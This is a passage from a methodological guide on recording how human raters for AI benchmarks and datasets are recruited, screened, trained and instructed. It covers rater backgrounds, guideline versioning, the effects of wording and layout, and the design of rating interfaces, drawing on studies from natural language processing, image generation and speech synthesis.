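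It is safest to have one group of raters score the old and new models' images together, and to use the published scores only to check whether the old models rank in the same order. The screening experiment included only one model, so it cannot show whether screening changes how models rank, though photographs beat Stable Diffusion in all four versions.

For most older scores, readers can't tell which qualification filters the raters had to pass. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 text-to-image papers. Of the 20 that used human raters, only two reported these filters.

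### What to record at each step

| Record | What a repeat collection can do with it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment channel, wording of the advertisement, start and end dates | Recruit from the same pool, and check whether the platform has changed since |
| Screening rules, copied from the platform's settings | Apply the same filters, or find the nearest equivalents elsewhere |
| Qualification test: every item, the answer key, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed | Give new candidates the same test |
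| Numbers invited, passed and dropped, with reasons | Compare pass rates, and budget for dropouts |
| Expertise and languages, and how the makers checked them | Look for people with the same knowledge |
| Pay per task, bonuses and median time per task | Offer a similar hourly rate |
| Work per rater: the limit, the actual totals, and who joined when | Spread the work in the same way |
| Practice items, with correct answers and explanations | Teach new raters the same standard |
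| Feedback: automatic messages, meeting notes, answers to raters' questions | Give the same corrections |
| Retraining: date, reason and content | Retrain at the same point, and compare votes from before and after |

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recorded most of this in *A Needle in a Haystack*, when they screened Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries. Candidates had to be in the US, with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They studied definitions and examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and then judged three summaries on six qualities each. The researchers' own ratings were the answer key, and a candidate could make at most one mistake. The last item included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers, which caught people who were not reading.

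Of 200 candidates, 62 failed this attention check and 26 passed the whole test. Those 26 could take on a longer job of ten tasks, but seven never started it and another seven didn't finish. That left 12 raters, at a total cost of $514.

In Zhang and colleagues' four rounds of 50 candidates, 5, 8, 5 and 8 people passed the test. Another team can check its own recruitment against these counts. If 25 of 50 passed in a repeat, the team would know before paying for any real ratings that its candidates or its test differed from the original. Recording hourly pay is also useful, because readers can't work it out from the price per task alone. The test paid about $2 an hour and the longer job $7.50.

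The phrase "we used a qualification test" can describe quite different tests. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) gave candidates five multiple-choice questions and accepted anyone who got three right. Of 200 candidates, 60% passed, compared with 13% in Zhang's test. During the real work, 10% of the items were questions with known answers, and Nangia and colleagues removed seven raters who got fewer than half of these right.

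A test also selects for agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Zhang and colleagues compared eight of their screened raters with 276 workers who had met only the basic settings. On a new task, alpha was 0.534 for the screened raters and 0.080 for the other workers. But on a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the screened raters and experts was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the data don't show whether the screened raters were right. On a subjective task, a strict test may also remove people with a legitimate minority view, and readers can judge this only if they can see the test items.

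Once makers publish an answer key, future candidates can look up the answers. Makers can wait to publish it until the collection has closed, and a team repeating the collection can add new items of the same kind.

Dataset creators can easily forget to record when each rater joined. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced annotators agreed on 62% of items in the second round, but agreement fell to 39% in the third, when a new annotator joined. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Without a record of who joined when, a reader might conclude that the third round's texts were harder.

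Dataset makers should also record what happened to the work of raters they removed. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which evaluates feedback on fiction, the researchers checked every rater after each batch, discarded the work of those who failed, and had other people redo about 360 responses. Readers also need the discarded answers to check whether the removals changed the results.

### A training process that others could repeat

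Mei and colleagues' audit of 284 papers is a good example of documented training, though its raters were reading papers rather than labeling a benchmark. Two lead researchers trained three students over three weeks. The table shows each step and the files that would let another team repeat it.

| Step | Files to publish |
|---|---|
| A group meeting to explain the 37 questions | Slides or a recording, and the version of the codebook in use that day |
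| Each student codes the same ten papers alone | The list of papers, the leads' answers with reasons, and the students' answers |
| One-on-one discussions of the differences, during which the leads also refined unclear definitions | A dated list of the changed definitions, and notes on how the leads settled each hard case |
| Each student codes five more papers alone | The papers, all the answers and the pass mark |
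| A lead checks 105 of the other readers' papers during the main work | A list of corrections |

Mei and colleagues published the final codebook, which clarifies the answer options, and a picture of the spreadsheet the readers used. Much of the teaching happened in one-on-one discussions, so that step is the hardest to repeat. Notes on the hard cases would preserve most of what matters in them.

Teams often lose their notes on how raters agreed to interpret the scoring guide. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes three contracted raters who scored five practice sessions, then met with a moderator to agree on how to read the guide's ambiguous parts. The team did not change the guide and kept only informal notes of the interpretations. New raters using the same guide would have to settle those cases again, perhaps differently.

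In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), raters compare two Chinese government directives and decide whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one, or concerns something else. Chang, Ang and Sun packaged the training as a guide, 90 practice pairs and a 30-pair test. Each practice pair comes with two earlier raters' original labels, the correct label and a written reason, so trainees can see where people go wrong.

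Crowdworkers who never meet can discuss their disagreements in writing. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of safety in AI tutoring, gave raters three worked examples for each of 11 risk categories: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. The raters then labeled a pilot batch and had to match at least 80% of the reference labels. The crowdworkers among them discussed their disagreements in a shared document, where a moderator replied. The benchmark's makers could release this document almost unchanged after removing names.

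Some training records are confidential. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, reports that all 32 of its annotators passed a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%. The team withheld the raw test files under its confidentiality terms with the annotators, so readers have to rely on the coordinator's report of the scores. Confidentiality justifies withholding each person's answers, but it usually doesn't cover the questions and answer key. With those, a reader could tell whether everyone passed because the training was good or because the test was easy.

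### Does training change the votes?

Agreement often rises during training, but most projects change several things at once. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labeled three batches of 50 documents, with kappa scores of 0.67, 0.72 and 0.88. After each batch, the annotators discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the guidelines. Practice, clearer guidelines or easier documents in the last batch could each explain the rise. Each remaining document went to a single annotator, so the researchers could not measure agreement on those documents.

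The gain can also be small. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students divided French citizens' contributions to a public consultation into separate arguments. After a feedback meeting, the average difference between their divisions fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on a measure where 0 means identical. One student missed the meeting and received a written report instead.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people, including psychologists, teachers and teenagers, to identify 20 techniques of social influence in dialogues. Everyone had a training session, labeled 30 texts, attended a question-and-answer session, labeled about 175 more, and then labeled the first 30 again from scratch. Alpha rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. The ten experts improved slightly (0.383 to 0.405) and the non-experts did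 not (0.290 to 0.286).

On average, raters kept only about 65% of their original technique labels the second time, although the total number of labels barely changed. They also worked faster and felt more competent. The study had no comparison group that skipped the practice, so some of the change may be the ordinary inconsistency of people judging the same item twice. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the results more favourably, partly because language models trained on the later labels did slightly better. Either way, an agreement score can stay stable while the labels change a lot, which is a good reason to record when each vote was cast.

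In the only randomised trial among these studies, Nangia and colleagues assigned crowdworkers to write reading-comprehension questions under one of four procedures. One group got a tutorial and then three rounds of feedback from experts. Among questions that human raters answered unanimously, people outscored a language model by 13.9 percentage points on those this group wrote and by 7.0 points on those an untrained group wrote. The trained writers had therefore produced harder questions that people could still answer. Feedback from other crowdworkers did not reliably help. The experts also dropped the weakest writers after each round, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training and how much from selection.

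Researchers sometimes assume that training helps without measuring its effect. The coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had no training or pilot round, and the paper explains some of their low agreement by saying that a trained team would probably have done better. That is likely, but none of these studies shows how much better.

Anyone repeating a collection will want to know whether training materials can bring new raters to the original raters' standard. Chang and colleagues have some evidence that they can. Two newly trained raters reached a kappa of 0.519 on the 30-pair test, close to the 0.527 that an earlier pair of raters had reached on 119 other pairs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the test deliberately included many borderline cases. Other dataset makers could copy the design by testing raters on unseen items before and after training,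 and publish both scores.

### Raters' age, gender, politics and other background

Raters' backgrounds matter most when the task is subjective. *Who Annotates in NLP?* cites findings that demographic characteristics affect ratings of offensiveness, and that social and political attitudes affect what people label as sexist. It recommends that papers on subjective topics report raters' age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation.

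*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes similar evidence. Raters were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. People from a region often called exaggerated depictions of it harmful, while outsiders might call them representative. In work on "jury learning", which lets a developer choose whose judgments count, changing the make-up of the jury changed 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. That difference is large enough to matter for a benchmark on which competing models score within a few points of each other.

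If the makers of a toxicity benchmark don't record the raters' backgrounds, a team that repeats the collection and gets different labels can't tell whether opinions have changed or whether it hired a different mix of people. A summary of the whole group's backgrounds is enough to recruit a similar mix. To test whether raters from different backgrounds voted differently, researchers need each vote linked to the rater's background, which raises the privacy questions that come with releasing raw votes.

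There are good reasons not to collect this information by default. It is often irrelevant. For example, a rater's politics should not affect whether they label a picture as a cat or a ship. Zhang and colleagues, whose raters judged summaries, chose not to collect data on ethnic origin or other characteristics that data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

Recording details about raters can also put them at risk. Munir and colleagues mention women in South Asia who may do annotation work in secret because of restrictive norms at home. A leaked file linking their gender, location and working hours could endanger them.

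Munir and colleagues also argue that broad categories are a poor guide to what a person knows, because two people of the same age, gender and race may have very different experience of the language in a post. They would rather researchers asked raters to describe relevant experience in their own words. Those answers are harder to count and to match when someone repeats the collection, and detailed ones may identify people more easily than a ticked box. A narrower question, such as which dialects a rater speaks at home, can avoid some of these problems.

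The size of the group also matters. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) describes nine annotators, four women and five men aged 20 to 40, whom the researchers chose for a range of ideological views. That variety suits the topic, but nine people are too few to estimate the effect of gender or ideology. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a dataset of political arguments with unstated premises, gives a summary profile of seven people: four men and three women, aged 24 to over 60, of Dutch, French, Iranian and Chinese nationality. A colleague could probably identify individuals in a team that small, even from the summary.

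The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since *Who Annotates in NLP?* also opposes needless collection. It is reasonable to ask only for characteristics that could plausibly change raters' answers to the items in the dataset, let raters decline, and publish totals for groups large enough that no individual can be identified. If the makers decide not to ask, they can say so in a sentence and give the reason, so that readers don't mistake the choice for an oversight.

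## Publishing the rater guidelines

Two groups of equally careful raters can label the same items differently if their instructions differ, so anyone who repeats a collection or uses its labels needs the rater guidelines exactly as the original raters saw them.

People outside the original team often cannot get the rater guidelines. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, checked two years of competitions registered with MICCAI, the largest society for medical image computing. MICCAI asks organisers in its reporting guideline for the labeling instructions or a link to them, yet 76% of the competitions reported none. Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking Like an Annotator*, tried to obtain the instructions for three widely used image benchmarks (COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages) and failed. Otani and colleagues reviewed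 20 text-to-image papers with human ratings and found that all of them gave the question and the answer options, but only five gave the instructions.

### What to publish

The best thing to publish is the document the raters used, saved as a file, rather than a version tidied up for the paper. It should include:

- the exact question and answer options, with any pictures, links and translations that raters saw
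- a definition of each label
- worked examples with the correct answer and the reason for it, including some close calls
- rules for hard cases
- what to do when unsure
- every earlier version, with its dates and the votes gathered under it

The instruction for unsure raters is easy to leave out of published guidelines, but it changes the votes. Nie and colleagues told raters to pick the best option when in doubt, so doubt shows up in ChaosNLI as split votes. If raters had been allowed to skip items, it would show up as missing votes.

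Clarifications that the dataset's makers send to raters during labeling are also part of the guidelines. An email telling raters to ignore sarcasm can change the labels as much as an edit to the written guidelines can.

If raters saw only the question, the dataset's makers should say so. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) reviewed 74 papers. Of these, 32 described definitions or examples given to raters, and seven indicated that raters had only the question. The other 35 gave no information, so readers can't tell whether the raters received instructions.

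Users need the rater guidelines to know what a benchmark measures, even if detailed rules might help a developer tune a system to the test. The guidelines can also serve as prompts for language models that label data. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that guidelines substantially improved the models' labels on every dataset tested.

### How wording changes the labels

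Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording change answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, which is a concern for benchmarks that measure quality, offensiveness or bias.

Otani and colleagues tested two wordings of their fidelity and alignment questions on 200 image-text pairs before settling on one. The general version used typical scale labels and asked about the image's overall quality. The specific version had more precise labels, and its fidelity question asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real. Raters agreed more with the specific version:

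| Agreement (alpha) | General wording | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The paper lists these figures with alignment first for the general wording but fidelity first for the specific one, so a reader who pairs them in order would wrongly think that agreement on fidelity rose from 0.07 to 0.39. In the screening experiment, raters who passed the same filters had the same agreement, 0.39 for fidelity and 0.26 for alignment, which confirms the pairing in the table.

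Both gains are large, but all four values are far below the 0.667 needed for even tentative conclusions, and the team compared the two wordings only once. For fidelity, they also changed what the question was about. A picture can be sharp and attractive and still look obviously AI-generated, so some of the gain may come from asking an easier question. Two papers that both report "fidelity" may have measured different things, and readers could tell only from the exact wording.

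A newer experiment, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the definition. In it, 354 people in the US each rated six news articles for four kinds of bias, on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, every rater was randomly given one of three definitions based on the research literature, in a short or a long version. Across raters, every definition was applied to the same 300 articles.

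The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when it was defined as biased word choice, 3.40 when it was defined as grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it was defined as demeaning labels. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average article was rated somewhat biased under the first definition and mostly unbiased under the last. Raters found all the definitions about equally clear, so confusion probably doesn't explain the differences.

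The effect was smaller for the other kinds of bias. The largest gap between definitions was 0.34 points for gender bias, 0.21 for context bias and 0.19 for political bias. Raters with the same definition agreed most on political bias (alpha 0.56, against 0.11 to 0.18 for the others), perhaps because people already share an idea of what it is. Agreement on the other three was so low that a single article's rating depended heavily on who rated it, even though the definitions shifted averages over many articles.

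Wessel and colleagues also cite a review of 115 media bias datasets, most of which used varying and often unstated definitions. A developer who pools two of these datasets because both have a "linguistic bias" label may be mixing two different concepts.

### Longer guidelines are not always better

In the same experiment, the long definitions added explanation and examples without changing the concept. They made a difference only to ratings of linguistic bias, which averaged 3.50 with the long definitions and 3.24 with the short ones.

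Rädsch and colleagues also found little benefit from extra text. They had 864 people mark the medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images, following either minimal written instructions, longer ones with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer ones with pictures. The longer text did not reduce severe errors, which they defined as annotations that scored zero against the correct one. Adding pictures cut severe errors by a median of 34% across the five companies and platforms that supplied the raters, mostly on difficult images.

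Precise rules helped annotators in a study by Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They borrowed the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", which someone has to interpret in each case. They randomly gave 307 annotators rules, incomplete rules or standards for labeling images. Annotators with rules were 14% more accurate than those with standards and reported trouble with fewer images. But rules take time to apply. The most accurate group, which had both rules and a bonus for accuracy, took 32% longer per image than the fastest group, which had standards and no bonus.

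Extra text may help mainly when it settles cases that the short text leaves open. That would only partly explain these results, because the longer text in the surgical study did cover unusual cases. Some things, such as where a half-hidden instrument ends, may also be easier to show than to describe. Readers can't judge guidelines by their length, and dataset makers who publish the text without the pictures may be leaving out the most useful part.

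### Examples that raters copy

Examples can also push raters towards a narrow version of the task, especially when the raters write items instead of judging them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks that crowdworkers had written from instructions with examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a benchmark followed the most common phrase pattern among them, and so did about 61% of the items that the crowdworkers wrote. In Quoref, a reading test about what words in a passage refer to, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name" or something similar, and so did about 59% of the collected questions.

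The match alone doesn't prove that the examples were the cause, since some phrasings come naturally with a task. The team therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions, and collected responses from ten participants:

| Share of questions with the dominant pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how long events last ("how long") | 68% | 38% |
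| Quoref ("What is the name") | 32% | 8% |

Even without examples, 38% of the questions in the first row used "how long", so part of that pattern comes from the task. The rest probably comes from the examples, though ten people is a small sample.

This affects how to interpret a score. When Parmar and colleagues trained language models on seven of the benchmarks, the smaller version of one model scored about 7% lower on test items without the pattern than on items with it, and the larger version about 3% lower. The gap may be smaller still for today's much larger models, but a benchmark in which most questions take one form still tests only part of the skill it is named for.

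The team could detect the problem only because two of its members had already helped collect the instructions from the benchmarks' makers for an earlier project. Among other remedies, the paper suggests showing each rater a different random sample from a growing pool of examples, which makes good records even more important. Makers who do this should publish the whole pool and record which examples each rater saw.

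### One fixed reading, or each rater's own view

Makers of a benchmark on a subjective topic have to decide whether raters should apply a set of rules or give their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive, and recommends choosing one deliberately because each suits a different use. A social media company that wants a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ between groups needs descriptive ones.

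They also tested how much the choice matters. They randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful:

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
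| Short definition | Same as full guidelines | A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters agreed far more when they used the detailed guidelines. This shows that 20 people can apply the same rules consistently, but their labels aren't necessarily more accurate, because the rules themselves could be wrong. Publishing the guidelines also lets anyone who disagrees with the rules read them and object.

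Users need to know whether a benchmark is prescriptive or descriptive because the same votes mean different things under each approach. Suppose raters split three to two on whether a post is hateful. In a prescriptive benchmark, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the makers should fix the problem. In a descriptive benchmark, the split may accurately record what people think, and a majority vote would discard the minority's view. Similarly, a system's answer that differs from the majority label breaks a rule in a prescriptive benchmark, but may match the view of a reasonable minority in a descriptive one.

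Descriptive labels represent a population only if the dataset's makers recruit enough people from it, which can take dozens or hundreds of raters per item. Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, so raters use their own judgment for the rest. Röttger and colleagues think that most existing language datasets mix the two approaches unhelpfully, because their makers neither encouraged personal views nor wrote rules detailed enough to suppress them.

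A single phrase can also cause a mixture. The raters in the media bias experiment had fixed definitions, but the statement they rated began "In my opinion", which may have led some of them to use their own standard. Makers can prevent most confusion with one sentence at the top of the guidelines saying whether raters should apply the rules or give their personal view.

### Why a summary in the paper is not a substitute

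The short-definition group got about as much information as a typical paper gives its readers. Its raters agreed with each other as little as the people who gave their own views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. A team that tried to repeat the full-guidelines collection using only a summary would probably collect its raters' own opinions instead.

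Summaries also tend to leave out exceptions. Chang, Ferroni and colleagues describe a driving dataset whose makers told annotators not to label vehicles outside the drivable area. Without the instructions, each unlabeled car in a car park looks like a mistake. A developer might add the "missing" labels, or penalize a system for correctly ignoring the cars.

Laux and colleagues give a similar example from content moderation. Facebook's public Community Standards ban content that glorifies violence but leave moderators to decide what that covers. According to accounts they cite, the company also had non-public Implementation Standards with explicit instructions for handling graphic images. Someone with only the public document could not have predicted many of the moderators' decisions.

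Researchers can partly reconstruct lost guidelines from the finished labels. Chang, Ferroni and colleagues built a program that searches a labeled image dataset for the pictures and short descriptions that best represent each category. When people chose between these and the original instructions for NuImages, a driving dataset, they preferred the reconstructed ones 44% of the time. But the program can't yet produce examples of what not to label, so it would probably miss the rule about vehicles outside the drivable area.

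### Recording which clause each label rests on

Even with the full guidelines, a reader usually can't tell which part a rater applied to an item. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2026), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that raters record this. Raters see the numbered clauses but not the final labels, and for each item they choose the clauses that apply. The dataset's makers then convert the clauses to labels with a fixed table, in which clause 3, for instance, might mean "subjective".

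In the 2024 preprint, Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on 200 sentences from news articles, which raters had to classify as subjective or objective under 12 clauses. One pair of raters chose labels in the usual way, and another pair chose clauses. They worked through two batches of 100 sentences:

| | Usual method | Clause method |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels (alpha), batches 1 and 2 | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
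| Agreement on clauses (alpha), batches 1 and 2 | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Average time per batch | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

The pair using the clause method chose different clauses for 115 of the 200 sentences but still gave the same label to 66 of them. The usual method would have counted all 66 as agreement, although the raters had different reasons. The pair using the usual method said they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the rules by then, but their labels don't show whether they had.

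With only two raters per method, we can't conclude much from the small difference in label agreement. The extra time is harder to dismiss, since the method took two and a half times as long. Ruggeri and colleagues warn that raters asked for a label and a clause together could pick the label first and then look for a clause to justify it.

For a large benchmark, it is probably enough to use the clause method on a sample of items, particularly during the pilot. This can show the makers which clauses to rewrite. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) collected judgments on separate criteria in a task about persuasive claims in commercial documents, and found that the unstable judgments were concentrated in a few criteria. Makers with similar results could tighten the guidelines for those criteria instead of rewriting all the guidelines.

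Clause records are also useful when the guidelines change. If the makers revise clause 4, they can start by rechecking the items for which raters chose it. They should also look for items that only the new wording covers.

### Keeping every version

Guidelines nearly always change during a project, because raters ask the dataset's makers about confusing cases and the makers add rules. The final document therefore often differs from the one raters followed for the earlier items.

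*EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial abstracts with the trial outcomes marked, is a good example of numbering guideline versions. The makers revised their draft guidelines after batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts, then finalized version 1. Annotators labeled another 360 abstracts under version 1, and the makers then made three key updates to produce version 2. Someone with only version 2 would not have the guidelines that annotators followed for those 360 abstracts.

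The simplest approach is to save a dated copy of the guidelines each time they change and add a version number column to the raw vote file. A change log then records what changed and why.

### A worked example

Suppose a team is building a prescriptive benchmark for detecting offensive comments. It has 1,000 items and collects five votes on each. Clause 3 of version 1.0 reads:

> Mark a comment as offensive if it contains an insult.

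After a week, the team looks at the items that raters disagreed on. Item 212 is the comment "My landlord called me a lazy parasite for asking him to fix the heating." Three raters marked it offensive because it contains an insult, and two marked it not offensive because the writer is complaining about the insult.

Both readings of the clause are reasonable, so replacing or retraining the raters would not help. The team decides that the benchmark should measure whether the writer is being offensive, and replaces the clause:

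> 3. Mark a comment as offensive if the writer insults someone.
> 3a. If the writer repeats another person's insult, mark the comment as offensive only if the writer agrees with it. "He called me a parasite" is not offensive. "He called her a parasite, and he's right" is offensive.
> 3b. If you can't tell whether the writer agrees, mark the comment as not offensive and tick "unsure".

The new clause works more like a rule than a standard. It includes two similar examples and tells raters what to do when in doubt. To write it, the team had to decide what the benchmark is for, which the old wording had left to each rater. If the benchmark were descriptive, the team should have left the split among raters alone.

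The team then records the change:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, replacing 1.0 |
| Date | 9 March 2026 |
| Change | Clause 3 reworded; 3a and 3b added |
| Reason | Raters split 3–2 on item 212 because clause 3 did not cover repeated insults |
| Votes under version 1.0 | Items 1–400, 2–8 March, 2,000 votes |
| Earlier items affected | 37 items that repeat another person's insult, found by rereading all 400 |
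| Action | Five new votes on each of the 37 under version 1.1 (185 votes), from raters who had not seen them; old votes kept |

The team rereads the items because a search for quotation marks would have missed item 212, which has none around the insult. It collects votes on the remaining 600 items under version 1.1. In the finished benchmark, 637 reference labels rest on version 1.1 and 363 on version 1.0, so the team has to publish both versions. Because it kept the old votes for the 37 items, anyone can count how many labels changed with the new clause.

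## Recording the rating interface

Two teams can give raters the same guidelines and still collect different votes if one shows a single answer per screen and the other shows two. The interface is everything a rater sees and uses while judging, including the scale, the layout, the order of items and the buttons. When researchers have changed these details but kept the items fixed, a different system has sometimes ranked first.

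### The same 200 recordings in more than ten tests

Researchers usually evaluate speech synthesizers with a mean opinion score (MOS) test, which averages the ratings listeners give to recordings, one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. For *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) collected a human recording of each of 50 sentences and a synthesized version from each of three systems (FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS). They used the same 200 clips in more than ten MOS tests, collecting nine ratings per clip in each test and changing only the listeners or the wording of the test.

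Four of the tests differed in wording. For each one, the team used the platform Prolific to recruit nine people in the US whose first language was English. Nobody took part in more than one test.

| Question and labels | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human recordings | Average minutes per listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How natural? One-word labels ("Fair") | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 | 32 |
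| How natural? Explained labels ("Fair - Neither natural nor unnatural speech") | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 43 |
| As above, plus a list of things to listen for, such as intonation and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 | 52 |
| How distorted? Labels from "very annoying" to "imperceptible" | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 52 |

VITS came first in two versions, second in one and last in one. Listeners in the distortion test answered a different question, so its scores can be expected to differ, but listeners in the other three versions all rated naturalness. In interviews, the listeners who had seen one-word labels said they had considered fluency, pronunciation, robotic sounds and noise, which is close to the list in the third version.

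The evidence that wording alone changes the order of the systems on naturalness is weaker than it looks, because each version had only nine listeners. In another test, nine US listeners on Prolific saw the explained labels and rated VITS above Tacotron2, 3.12 to 3.02. The only stated difference from the other test with those labels is that these listeners were not required to have English as their first language. A gap of a tenth of a point can therefore reverse even when the wording stays the same. VITS's lead of 0.78 on distortion is much too large to explain this way.

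The choice of listeners also changed the ranking. Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records rated FastSpeech2 slightly above Tacotron2 (3.70 to 3.61). Chiang and colleagues then kept only the 29 workers who had reliably picked the human recording in a ten-pair test, and Tacotron2 led by 3.51 to 3.17. Across all the tests, they got at least three different rankings of the three systems. They do not say which is right, since nobody knows the true order, and they recommend only reporting every detail.

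Few speech papers document their rating interface. Of 80 Interspeech 2022 papers with mean opinion score (MOS) tests, 51 gave none of the instructions. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from 2021 and 2022 and also found that most left out the scale labels, the step size and the instructions. The step size matters because nine of the 80 papers let listeners give half points, although the standard procedure uses whole ones. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019) used half points to separate good systems a little better at the top of the scale.

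Even a careful description of a rating interface can be ambiguous. Chiang and colleagues list 1 as "Poor" and 2 as "Bad" in the one-word labels, but 1 as "Bad" and 2 as "Poor" in the labels with explanations. A screenshot of the interface would show whether listeners saw two different orders or the paper contains a mistake.

### How many questions, and which other systems

Raters often answer several questions about each item, and dataset makers have to decide whether to put the questions on one screen. *Annotation Sensitivity* tested this with 3,000 Twitter posts. It randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a task, all with the same definitions and examples, and collected three votes per post in each version.

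| Version | Posts marked offensive | Posts marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per post, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per post, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for up to 50 posts, then offensive language for the same posts | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for up to 50 posts, then hate speech for the same posts | 59.0% | 31.8% |

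Raters marked the fewest posts as offensive or hateful when both questions were on one screen. The researchers suspect this layout is also the most common, since it takes the fewest clicks. In the two versions where raters went through the posts once for each question, they marked more posts for whichever problem they judged first, possibly because they were tired by the second pass.

The team also trained text classifiers on the votes from each version and tested them on the votes from every version. Classifiers scored lower than average on offensive language when the test labels came from the one-screen version, so the layout of the rating interface can change a model's score even when the posts are the same.

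Users can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because an earlier experiment that the paper cites found the opposite effect. In that experiment, the one-screen layout produced the highest share of offensive labels (40.0%, against 35.4% and 33.8% with two screens).

Ratings also depend on what else the rater judges in the same session. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, took a MOS test of 187 systems and ran four new tests using the same recordings from only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the recordings, so good systems got lower scores when the bad ones were removed. The largest drop was 1.28 points on the five-point scale, for the system that came last among the top 11.

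The ranking of those 11 also changed a lot. Its correlation with the original ranking was only 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But the original test had found only two statistically significant differences among the 11, and the new test confirmed both, so the systems that swapped places had been nearly tied. The new test found 25 significant differences. Testing similar systems together is therefore a good way to tell them apart, but the scores are not comparable with those from a broader test.

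Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Tacotron 2 received a mean rating of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Part of the decline could well be because raters heard it alongside better systems in the later studies, though the listeners, sentences and set-ups also differed. A benchmark that publishes mean ratings should name every system that raters judged, including any it doesn't report ratings for.

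### One output at a time, or two side by side

Of the 20 text-to-image papers with human ratings that Otani and colleagues reviewed, ten had raters choose the best of several images, nine had them rank images, and three used a rating scale. Papers seldom discuss whether their rating method is valid.

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared four rating formats on the same images from four models. Raters scored on a scale how well one image matched its prompt, marked each word of the prompt, answered questions about the prompt's details, or compared two images side by side. On prompts from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.67 with the scale, close to the best model's 0.68. With the detailed questions, it came last with 0.76, while the other models scored 0.83 or more.

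Ratings of single images predicted raters' side-by-side preferences between two images only about 70% of the time. The formats agreed much better on prompts that raters found easy to judge, and on one such set all four produced the same model ranking. The choice of format therefore matters most for prompts that are vague or need special knowledge.

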